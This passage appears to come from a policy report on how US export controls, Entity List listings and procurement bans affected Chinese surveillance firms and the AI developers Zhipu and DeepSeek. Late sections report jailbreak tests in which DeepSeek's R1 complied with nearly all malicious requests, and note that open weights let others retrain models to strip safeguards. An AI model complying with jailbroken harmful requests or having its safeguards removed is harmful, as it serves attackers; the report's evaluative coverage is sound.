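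Hikvision took much longer to end its contracts in Xinjiang. It had won five projects there worth a little under 2 billion yuan in total. That sum, due over several years, equalled about 4% of its revenue for 2018 alone. In early 2019 it hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review the projects, and it later published his conclusion that it had not knowingly taken part in human rights abuses. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported, citing a company filing, that Hikvision had ended the contracts.

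Hikvision's exit probably resulted from several accumulated pressures, including the Western sales bans and the poor finances of the local governments that were supposed to pay. A company reacting to the 2019 listing alone would hardly have waited five years. Hikvision had already installed the equipment, and nothing suggests that the police had to take the cameras down, so the exit may have changed the company's client list more than life in Xinjiang. The same doubt applies to the machines Sandvine sold in Egypt.

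Hikvision had continued that kind of work elsewhere in China, which suggests it was not trying to show Washington that it had reformed. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that the company had won a contract for a "smart campus" at a university in Fujian province, where the tender included a request for alerts about students suspected of fasting during Ramadan.

Reform would have cost Hikvision little money but would probably have had serious political consequences for the company. A state-owned defence electronics group controls Hikvision, and the Chinese government denies that there are abuses in Xinjiang. If Hikvision had publicly refused to supply the police there, it would have contradicted its controlling shareholder. C in the simple rule given earlier was therefore far greater than the value of five contracts, and a foreign government can do little to reduce the political part of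 it.

Officials also gave the companies little reason to think that reform would get them off the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its rule why it was listing the eight companies but set no conditions for removal. Hikvision said in 2019 that it had spent a year talking to US officials about their concerns. No public record shows that officials gave it a list of steps to take, as they evidently did with Sandvine. None of the eight companies is known to have left the list.

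The FCC's 2022 order allowed Hikvision and Dahua to seek approval for new models if they submitted an acceptable plan to keep the equipment out of American government buildings, critical infrastructure and other security uses. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2024 but told the FCC to narrow its definition of critical infrastructure. The only condition offered therefore concerned the companies' customers in the United States, and the companies could meet it without changing anything they did in Xinjiang.

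The Commerce Department added the Chinese police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science to the Entity List over Xinjiang in 2020, then removed it in November 2023 as part of a deal in which China promised to act against the trade in fentanyl ingredients. The deal may have been good for the United States, but it gave listed companies a reason to wait, because it showed that their government might one day trade something else for their removal.

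### SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek

For the AI companies, raising money was the more immediate problem. SenseTime was about to list in Hong Kong when the Treasury barred Americans from investing in it on December 10, 2021. It postponed the sale, rewrote the documents to exclude American buyers, and listed before the end of the month, a delay of less than three weeks. It lost some foreign shareholders but still raised the planned sum of about $740 million, with state-backed Chinese funds among the main investors.

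Megvii never went public. It applied to list in Hong Kong in August 2019 but let the application lapse after the United States added it to the Entity List. It then applied in Shanghai in 2021 and withdrew in late 2024. Yitu withdrew its own Shanghai application in 2021. The American measures probably spoiled Megvii's Hong Kong attempt, but the Shanghai applications failed under Chinese regulators, who had their own reasons to be wary of loss-making AI companies. iFlytek had traded in Shenzhen since 2008, so the measures could not prevent it from going public.

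The embargo on parts was easier to get around. SenseTime told investors in its prospectus that the Entity List named only its Beijing subsidiary and did not cover the group's other companies. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that SenseTime had used subsidiaries to obtain restricted components, while iFlytek had rented time on Nvidia chips owned by others. The suspended rule on majority-owned subsidiaries is aimed at the first route.

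Both companies have since turned to Chinese chips. iFlytek went further and began training its language models on Huawei processors in 2023. The 2019 listing only partly explains this shift, because in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to every company in China, which gave unlisted competitors much the same reason to buy from Huawei.

These companies also lost academic partners because of the listings. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began reviewing a joint project with SenseTime within days, as WorldECR (2019) noted, and ended a research partnership with iFlytek in early 2020. Export rules did not require universities to cut all contact with listed companies, so the effect was mostly reputational.

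State contracts were an unreliable source of revenue for SenseTime. City management systems, including surveillance, brought in almost half its revenue in 2021. Then local governments cut spending and paid late, and total revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023. SenseTime recovered by selling generative AI, which made up more than 60% of its revenue in 2024. It does less surveillance work than it did when the United States listed it, but mainly because of these changes in demand rather than the listing. iFlytek, which sells a lot to schools, hospitals and courts, almost tripled its revenue between 2018 and 2024, to 23.3 billion yuan, but its profits were thin.

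### Listed firms compared with similar unlisted ones

A handful of well-known companies can't show what a listing does to a typical Chinese firm. Economists have therefore compared larger groups of listed firms with similar unlisted ones, usually by a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at listed firms) − (change at similar unlisted firms)

If listed firms' sales fall from 100 to 80 while those of comparable unlisted firms rise from 100 to 110, the estimated effect of the listing is −20 − 10 = −30. This assumes that both groups' sales would have changed by the same amount without the listing. That is a strong assumption because the firms officials choose to list are already unusual. Researchers try to support it by matching firms on industry and size and checking that the two groups' sales moved together in earlier years.

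*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, estimates the largest losses. The researchers started with 1,227 Chinese entries on the Entity List and found enough financial data for 149 firms between 2012 and 2024. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36% over five years. The losses grew with time, with revenue down 35% after one year and 82% after five, though only firms listed before 2020 contribute to the last figure.

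The large drop in sales is surprising because the listing restricts what a firm buys. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products may get worse without American parts, that the firm may be unable to fill orders, or that customers may see the listing as a warning. Their data can't separate these explanations. They found no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a firm can meet its debts. But they included only firms with at least three years of data after listing, so any that collapsed quickly are missing.

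These firms were also much smaller than Hikvision, whose revenue was some 70 times their pre-listing average of about 700 million yuan. A company of Hikvision's size can stockpile parts, redesign products and get a supplier's attention in ways that a firm with a few hundred employees can't.

In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) studied companies more like Hikvision, namely manufacturers and information technology firms traded in Shanghai or Shenzhen from 2015 to 2022. They matched each sanctioned firm with an unsanctioned one that had a similar estimated chance of being sanctioned, based on productivity, subsidies and other traits. In the first year, income did not change significantly. Total assets fell by about 6%, but this result did not hold under a second method. Government subsidies rose by about 23%.

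Listed firms whose suppliers could still get licences case by case built up inventories, while firms facing the stricter presumption of denial received more subsidies. Beijing seems to have directed its money to the companies the United States hit hardest. These subsidies make it harder for a foreign government to change a firm's behaviour, because they offset part of the penalty.

Studies disagree on whether listed firms do more research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that research intensity (research spending relative to a firm's size) rose by 16.58% in the year after listing. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in research spending, and argue that earlier results may reflect shrinking assets rather than more research. Shrinking assets can explain only part of the difference, because if spending stays the same, a 6% fall in assets raises the ratio by just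 over 6%. Different samples and methods probably account for some of the rest.

An older restriction had a clearer effect on research. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of certain products with military uses, regardless of the buyer. They compared firms that had imported those products with firms that had imported products officials dropped from the rule at a late stage. Research spending at the affected firms rose by 49.1% and patenting by 41.3%. These firms may have responded so differently from listed ones because the rule did not single out any company, which spared them the stigma of a listing.

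*Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, identified 182 listed firms in a global patent database and found, however, that their patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality. Firms that already had many patents suffered less. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. This suggests that listings damage research by cutting contacts as well as supplies, and that losing a partner such as MIT is more serious than a company's accounts would indicate.

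### What American suppliers lost

Listing a Chinese company also hurts its American suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) tracked the share prices of 156 American suppliers around the dates when the Commerce Department restricted their Chinese customers. The shares fell 2.5% more than the market would predict, a loss of $857 million in market value for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total. Compared with similar exporters to China, the suppliers' revenue then fell by 8.6% and their employment by 7.1%.

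The $130 billion is a fall in market value over a few weeks, not lost sales. It also covers restrictions on much larger buyers of American technology, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, so the surveillance companies can account for only a small part of it. Averages may also mislead. Bai and Li (2026) examined 545 suppliers and similar firms after the Huawei listing and argue that the financial result for each firm depends on whether it keeps supplying Huawei, stops, or starts.

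Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers cut more ties than the law required, dropping Chinese customers that were not on any list and taking on fewer new Chinese customers. The suppliers did not find replacements at home or in allied countries within three years.

The listed Chinese firms adapted faster. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers in other countries, especially American allies, sold more. Investors seem to have expected this. Zheng found in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* that shares in Chinese suppliers of listed firms rose by 3.48% more than expected around the announcement, while shares in American suppliers fell by about 2.9%.

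A firm that has just lost its American chips might make large concessions to get them back. Renewed access is worth much less once the firm has redesigned its products around Chinese chips and fears that the United States could cut it off again. If Washington had wanted to bargain with Hikvision over Xinjiang, it would have had the most to offer in 2019 and 2020.

### Were the listings meant to reform anyone?

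Many supporters of export controls would say that the 2019 listings were meant to control how American technology is used, so the companies' conduct is the wrong test of them. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said the listings would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", as Radio Free Asia reported. The same aim appears in the rule itself. On this view, a listing works if Hikvision has to build its police cameras without American parts, even if it keeps selling them to the same police. One moral argument for this view is that a country may refuse to take part in an abuse even if it can't stop it.

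In *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by the Washington think tank CSIS, a supporter of export controls concedes that they reduce American companies' sales. He argues that the relative position of American and Chinese firms matters more than those lost sales, and that effective controls must also block supplies from other countries. This argument is more persuasive for the most advanced chips than for surveillance cameras, which can use much simpler chips.

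The wording of the 2019 rule supports the denial view. Hikvision stayed in Xinjiang for five more years, but because officials set no terms, this does not show that it would have refused a clear offer. Its eventual exit also does not show that pressure works without an offer, because the exit came so late and could have had many other causes.

The listings were only moderately effective at denying access. SenseTime could buy through subsidiaries, iFlytek could rent what it could not buy, and the camera makers found other suppliers. If Albertson and colleagues are right, smaller firms shrank a great deal, which supporters of denial can fairly count as a success. But Hikvision, the biggest supplier named in 2019, had almost twice as much revenue in 2025 as in the year before its listing.

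## Zhipu and DeepSeek under United States restrictions

Zhipu and DeepSeek are Chinese companies that develop large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Both publish their main models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run the models without the developer. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. Officials approved adding DeepSeek that year, but the Trump administration held the listing back. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

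### Zhipu's listing and its safety promises

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019. The company calls its models GLM and has used the name Z.ai abroad since 2025. On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was adding Zhipu and a group of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. BIS said that they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through their AI research. It gave no details of any military project, and Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Listing the subsidiaries also made it harder for Zhipu to buy components through unlisted companies in its group, as SenseTime had done.

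Eight months earlier, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu was the only company from mainland China among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to assess whether their models could cause severe harm and to set thresholds beyond which the risk would be intolerable. They promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to explain how they would do this in a framework published before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

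BIS listed Zhipu less than four weeks before that deadline. Its rule did not mention the commitments or any safety measure that would earn removal. Zhipu can use the ordinary removal procedure, but a framework for testing dangerous capabilities would not address the accusation of helping the Chinese military. By the simple rule given earlier, the listing gave Zhipu no reason to improve its safety practice.

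Zhipu missed the Paris deadline. Mistral AI, a French signatory that had not been listed, also missed it, so Zhipu's failure can be explained without the listing.

### Revenue, investors and chips since the listing

The table shows Zhipu's results before and after it was added to the US Entity List. The figures up to 2024 come from the prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale, and those for 2025 from its annual results.

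| Year | Revenue (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 144 |
| 2023 | 125 | 788 |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,958 |
| 2025 | 724 | About 4,700 |

Zhipu's revenue grew about 2.5 times in 2024 and 2.3 times in 2025, its first year on the list. MiniMax, a Chinese competitor that was not on the list, grew about 2.6 times in 2025. This comparison gives no sign that the listing seriously hurt Zhipu's sales, but it is weak evidence because it covers only two companies and MiniMax earns much of its money from consumer apps abroad. Around 85% of Zhipu's 2024 revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers, and most of those customers were in China, where the US government has little influence over buyers.

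Chinese local governments helped cover Zhipu's losses. In March 2025, within two months of the listing, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together put in about 1.8 billion yuan. Shanghai state funds added 1 billion in July, bringing the total to about nine times Zhipu's 2024 revenue. This fits the rise in subsidies that Hayakawa and Yang found at listed firms, but Chinese cities were competing for AI companies anyway after DeepSeek's sudden success that winter.

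Zhipu went public in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, a week short of a year after the United States added it to the Entity List. It raised HK$4.35 billion, or about $560 million. MiniMax raised slightly more the next day. Zhipu's shares rose 13% on their first day while MiniMax's doubled, so investors may have valued Zhipu lower because it was on the Entity List. If so, the discount soon disappeared, because within two months Zhipu was trading at several times its offer price.

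The listing could do the most harm by restricting Zhipu's access to chips, but the company spent about 70% of its 2024 research budget on renting computing power. The export rules dealt mainly with the supply of chips, rather than with renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. Zhipu also kept access to American open-source software, since the rules do not cover software that anyone can download.

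In January 2026 Zhipu released an image generator trained entirely on Huawei's chips. The following month it adapted GLM-5, its new flagship language model, to run on chips from Huawei and several other Chinese makers. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so the GLM-5 work is weaker evidence of independence from American hardware than the image generator. Zhipu had to ration new subscriptions to its coding assistant that winter because it was short of chips. But the general restrictions on advanced chips may explain the shortage better than Zhipu's own entry on the list.

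Zhipu's output did not slow. The company released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, versions 4.6 and 4.7 later that year, and GLM-5 in February 2026, all with open weights. The listing probably pushed Zhipu towards Chinese chips and state investors. There is no public sign that it changed whom Zhipu supplied, and its effect on any military work is unknown because BIS never described that work.

### DeepSeek's listing, approved and then held back

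DeepSeek, founded in Hangzhou in 2023 by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model performed about as well as American models that cost much more. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), the White House confirmed on January 28 that the National Security Council was reviewing the model, and parts of the Pentagon were among the first to act against it. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around American chip controls.

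That year an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. The decision became public only in June 2026, in a Reuters report that appeared in Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said the administration had delayed the listing to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Listings of the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies were also pending. Committee approval normally comes shortly before a listing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*), so the delay was a political choice.

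The table sets the American measures beside the trade talks.

| Date | US measures | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Committee approves DeepSeek's listing | Truce in November |
| February 2026 | Pentagon posts and withdraws a list of Chinese military companies | Trump announces a visit to China |
| May 2026 | | Summit in Beijing |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek's listing still on hold | |
| July 2026 | DHS issues its order on DeepSeek | |
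| September 2026 | Agencies accuse DeepSeek of copying American models | Summit in Washington |
| October 2026 | DHS publishes its order | |
| November 2026 | Commerce Department tightens chip rules | Meeting in Shenzhen |

The Pentagon's list shows the same sensitivity to diplomacy. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, reported that the February version named 68 entities, including Alibaba and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon withdrew it the same day without explanation, one day after President Trump said he would visit China. In June, after the Beijing summit, the Pentagon sent an updated list to the Federal Register (2026).

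Withholding the listing may have been useful in talks with Beijing, but it gave DeepSeek almost no reason to change its conduct. The committee's approval was secret for months, so the company could hardly respond to it. When the news came out, the reported reason for the delay was relations between the two governments. Whether DeepSeek was listed might therefore have depended on the outcome of trade talks, whatever the company did about its ties to the military.

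The November meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping did not settle the matter. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a friendly hour of talks on November 19, the leaders' third meeting of the year, with disagreements over AI chips unresolved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not mention DeepSeek's listing among the results he gave the next day (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), and no listing had been announced by early December. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce and the suspension of the BIS rule on majority-owned subsidiaries both run until January 10, 2027.

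### The order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies

DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their computers before the trade talks had finished. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) dates the order to July 24, 2026. It appeared in the Federal Register on October 20. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates the secretary's letter to June 26, but the Associated Press, like Bot Mutiny, puts the order in late July. The Washington summit took place between the July and October dates. DHS has not explained the delay in publication, which may have been purely administrative.

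The order rests on the 2018 federal procurement law and followed a recommendation from the council of agencies that the law created. Civilian agencies had to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and had to remove their products, except from national security systems, which other rules cover. A law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. An agency that needs an exception must give a "compelling justification" to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

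DHS based the order mainly on DeepSeek's location in China, where the company keeps its servers and the law gives the security services wide access to private companies' systems. DHS wrote that DeepSeek collects personal information from people who open accounts and may track their devices, and that government employees might reveal sensitive information in their prompts. It added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Johnson notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply equally to American AI services.

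DeepSeek could fix some of these problems by repairing its iPhone app, collecting less data or storing Americans' data outside China, but it can't change Chinese law or stop being a Chinese company. In a September advisory, the National Security Agency and two other agencies made more serious accusations about DeepSeek's conduct. They accused it and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and said the companies had made millions of requests to American models. DHS did not use these accusations or cite the advisory in its order, so the stated grounds for the ban would remain even if DeepSeek stopped copying American models.

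Under the procurement law, when the council notifies a supplier of a recommendation, it may describe steps that could lead it to withdraw the recommendation, but it doesn't have to. Neither DHS nor DeepSeek has disclosed any such steps. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that a supplier has few options once an order is issued.

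The part of the order that matters more for open weights covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Suppose an American company runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own servers in Virginia and sells the Department of Labor a document search tool built on it. The department has to remove the tool or get an exception, even though no prompt ever reaches China. It is less clear whether the order covers a different model trained on some examples that DeepSeek generated. DeepSeek has released versions of Meta's and Alibaba's models trained this way.

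PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that contractors may not supply an excluded product or use one in performing a contract to which a FASCSA order applies. The National Law Review noted after the government's first such order that "use" has no clear definition. The term might cover programmers who sometimes ask a DeepSeek model for help on federal work.

### How open weights weaken both levers

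A developer pays for the chips, data and staff needed to train an open model before releasing it. It then posts the model's parameters on a public website, usually under a licence that lets anyone run, modify or sell the model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than an acknowledgement, and Zhipu has used the same licence for recent GLM models.

Downloads bring the developer no direct revenue, though they can help it indirectly by building its reputation, attracting recruits and bringing in customers who later pay for its own service. A ban on American downloads would therefore not take away a sale. A sales ban would affect only the smaller part of the business that charges money.

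If the United States put DeepSeek on a trade restriction list, every company that had already downloaded its models could keep running them, and DeepSeek couldn't disable those copies even if it wanted to. A government can order known companies to delete a model, but it can't search every laptop and rented server. The machines that Sandvine sold to Egypt present a related difficulty, though each was a physical object in one place.

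Companies in the denying country can then serve the model themselves. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 on their cloud services within about ten days of its release. Cerebras, a California chipmaker, has hosted Zhipu's GLM models although Zhipu is on the Entity List. This is legal because the listing covers only what Americans send to Zhipu, so American customers can use a listed company's model on American chips that the company may not buy.

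A ban on a developer's service can leave most American use of its model in place. To take invented figures, suppose Americans send 100 million requests a day to a Chinese model, 90 million through American hosts and 10 million through the developer's own paid service. If the government blocks the paid service, the developer loses all its American revenue, but 90% of the use continues. If the developer's customers then move to American hosts, use may not fall at all. The developer's loss from exclusion depends on its share of hosting, while any risk from the model depends on total use.

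Input denial is weaker too, because a finished model can be used without further work from its developer. Cutting off chips can slow the training of the next version but does not affect the current one. The developer may also need fewer chips, because it can leave much of the serving of foreign customers to companies that have plenty of them.

Open release also limits what conduct a government could hope to change. NSO could in principle monitor its customers' systems and cut off an abusive customer, but DeepSeek can't do this once someone has downloaded its model. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 in February 2025 to remove Chinese censorship, and others could use similar methods to remove safeguards. The developer's important decisions come before release, when it chooses what to test, which dangerous abilities to train out and whether to publish the weights.

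The Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua made part of this argument in the state newspaper Global Times, saying that Washington can block open models inside federal agencies but can't contain their wider adoption (Zhang 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). Zhang also cites CNBC figures on OpenRouter, a platform that lets programmers choose among many models. Since February 8, 2026, Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of the text that US companies processed there each week, peaking at 46%. OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices and switch easily, so the share across all American companies is probably lower.

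### What a government can still reach

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report raising concerns about American companies' use of Chinese models (covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. They warned that replacing the models later would take years.

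Blacklisting individual developers would also leave gaps. Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, for example, would not affect companies' use of other Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cursor's maker built one of its own models on Moonshot AI's Kimi.

The chairmen therefore proposed keeping Chinese open models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, whichever company made them, and building up American open models as an alternative. A rule for contractors could work because they have federal contracts to lose and already must certify what they supply. It could also affect companies that aren't yet contractors, since a company that hopes to win a federal customer may avoid DeepSeek from the start. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models*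 (2026) expected the DHS order to influence software companies and cloud providers in this way.

Hosting companies are the most practical target for a wider ban. A few large cloud providers serve many of the customers who lack the hardware or skills to run a big model, and all of these providers have offices and bank accounts in the United States. The Commerce Department might be able to reach them through its rules on foreign information technology, which it used in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the country. It is less clear that those rules could also stop an American company from running a model it downloaded for free, and the company might challenge the ban in court. Even if hosting were banned, committed users could still run the model themselves.

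The developer's own paid service is easier to block because it has a known address and needs to collect payments. Italy and South Korea have acted against DeepSeek's app. Blocking would matter more to a developer trying to earn money abroad, as Zhipu is with its coding subscription, than to one whose foreign users mostly download its models. Conditional access could therefore become more effective against Zhipu if its foreign subscriptions grow.

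Finally, restrictions could target later versions. AI models go out of date quickly, and a company that has built a product on DeepSeek will usually want the next release. A ban on new versions would not affect existing copies directly, but they would become a worse choice every few months. Chip controls could delay new versions or make them smaller without a ban. Both measures would take time to work, and customers might switch to another open Chinese model.

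The House chairmen's proposals exclude models by country of origin, so none of them would give a Chinese developer a reason to test its models more carefully. The category bans on foreign-made routers have the same weakness as a way to influence conduct. Excluding models by origin makes sense if the fear is of hidden flaws inserted for Beijing, because no outside test can yet rule those out with confidence.

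### China's countermeasures

Beijing has responded to American restrictions with threats, controls of its own and efforts to reduce their effect. After the DHS order, the foreign ministry accused Washington of defining national security too broadly. The commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantial harm, as Zhang reported. In June, by contrast, Beijing had been responding to a reported decision to delay blacklisting DeepSeek. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry urged the United States to stop using trade as a weapon, and quotes Chinese experts who called the delay a positive signal.

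China's control over minerals has been its most effective means of retaliation. The Washington Examiner's *Trump touted success of Xi meeting* quotes Bessent's estimate that China controls about 90% of the processing of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need. In the autumn 2025 truce, Beijing paused new export controls on rare earths for a year, and Trump in return paused the rule extending the Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries. This is direct evidence that China can use trade pressure to weaken the Entity List. The link to DeepSeek is consistent with this pattern but comes from unnamed sources.

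China also has a blacklist, the unreliable entity list, which it uses to bargain. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry extended its suspension of measures against 11 American organisations from November 10, under the trade deal the two governments negotiated in September. Both governments now keep penalties ready and postpone them by a few weeks or months at a time.

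Beijing has turned away American chips, which leaves the United States with less to offer. It opened a security investigation into Nvidia's H20 that led to an effective import ban, and it did not relent when Washington allowed exports of the more powerful H200, according to South China Morning Post's *China's AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice*. DeepSeek announced in April 2026 that it was moving to Huawei's chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, though he thought China's own chips were probably many years behind. An American offer of chips in return for better conduct would be worth little to a developer whose government discouraged it from accepting them.

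The United States has meanwhile moved to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power overseas. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies use. If officials can enforce this change, it could put more pressure on Zhipu than its own listing has. But it applies to Chinese developers generally, so it gives no individual developer a way to earn back access.

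In October 2026, the week before the DHS order became public, China proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). If the plan treats open weights as an export, Chinese developers might need Beijing's permission to publish their best models, and without it, American hosts could lose access to new versions. Models already published would stay online.

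The proposal could also complicate any safety condition set abroad. A foreign regulator that wanted to inspect an unreleased model might have to wait for a Chinese export licence. Israel's defence ministry had similar control over NSO's exports, but Israel wanted to avoid further American listings. China is a rival of the United States and has its own reasons for controlling powerful models.

Washington has so far made its safety requests to the Chinese government rather than to Chinese companies. The September summit produced an agreement to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent said the leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement ties an AI developer's access to how it tests or releases its models.

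### What changed in the developers' published safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers' public record on safety. Zhipu received a D in December 2024, before the listing, then an F in July 2025 and a D in December 2025. DeepSeek entered the index in July 2025 with an F and also rose to a D that December. The best grade any company received in 2025 was a C+.

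These grades are not evidence that the listing improved Zhipu's practice. Zhipu's grade was the same at the end of the year as at the start, and DeepSeek, which was not on the Entity List, improved as much as Zhipu did in the second half of 2025. The institute changed some of its indicators between editions, so small changes in the grades may come from the scoring. It also warned in July 2025 that its index gives credit for public disclosure and voluntary self-governance, which are less common among Chinese companies, partly because China already regulates AI by law.

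Zhipu's failure to publish a safety framework is firmer evidence, because the company had promised to publish one. By December 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, and neither Zhipu nor DeepSeek was among them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, also counted twelve companies that had published or updated such frameworks during 2025. Zhipu had not kept its promise to publish, even if it did careful safety work internally. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. Both companies joined a domestic safety pledge in December 2024, before either faced a federal measure.

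Zhipu published some safety results in its 2025 technical report on GLM-4.5, including scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, privacy and illegal activities. A model can choose the right answer in such a test and still help a user who asks for something dangerous. The scores also don't measure whether the model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, which is closer to what the Seoul commitments were about.

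DeepSeek made a clearer change. Its first paper on R1, in January 2025, had very little on safety. The revised version that *Nature* published that September included a long safety assessment, in which DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and found that an external filter improved safety. Peer review probably prompted the change, since *Nature* reported that DeepSeek had added detail on safety in response to the reviewers' comments. DeepSeek wanted to publish in a leading journal, and the reviewers could ask for specific changes in return. No American official is known to have made DeepSeek a comparable offer.

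DeepSeek may also do more testing than it publishes. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company had tested its models for "frontier risks" such as the ability to copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not release the results. Chinese rules also require developers to assess public chatbots and register them with the authorities, who do not normally publish the assessments. Outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether DeepSeek's testing improved, worsened or stayed the same after the American restrictions.

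Independent tests of the models avoid some of this uncertainty, because open weights let anyone examine them. In January 2025, Cisco researchers tested R1 on 50 harmful requests using automated jailbreaking, a way of defeating a model's safeguards, and it complied with all of them. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested a newer version of R1 with a common jailbreaking technique. It complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. The two tests used different requests and methods, so the difference between 100% and 94% does not show improvement. Both tests came before the DHS order, so they can't show any response to it.

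American officials offered little newer evidence in 2026. One source for the DHS order was the security company NowSecure's analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app, published in February 2025, almost a year and a half earlier. Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but did not name Zhipu or DeepSeek. Looking for an effect of the restrictions would require running the same tests on each company's models from before and after them, alongside models from Chinese developers that faced no restrictions of their own.

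The Commerce Department could test a listed developer's new models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Because the department also chairs the committee that decides on Entity List removals, it could take the results into account when the developer asks to come off the list. It has never publicly offered Zhipu such an arrangement.

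## ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok: national blocks and the changes that lifted them

The US government has never told Zhipu or DeepSeek what would restore their access, but other governments have bargained with foreign AI developers over restoring access. Italy set conditions for the return of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in 2023. DeepSeek resumed downloads in South Korea in 2025 after changing its privacy practices there, but it remained banned in Italy. In early 2026 three South-East Asian countries blocked and then restored Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. These measures applied only to services the developers ran themselves, not to downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models.

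| Service and country | Restriction | Time until access returned | Main changes | Where the changes applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Ban on using Italians' data, March 30, 2023 | 29 days | Privacy notice, objection forms, age question | Italy, with some across Europe |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Ban on using Italians' data, January 30, 2025 | Ban still in force in March 2026 | New privacy policy, EU representative | Europe |
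| DeepSeek, South Korea | Agreed halt to new downloads, February 15, 2025 | 72 days | Korean privacy policy, training opt-out, end to some data transfers | Mostly South Korea |
| Grok, Indonesia | Block, January 10, 2026 | 22 days | Limits on editing photos of real people | Partly worldwide |
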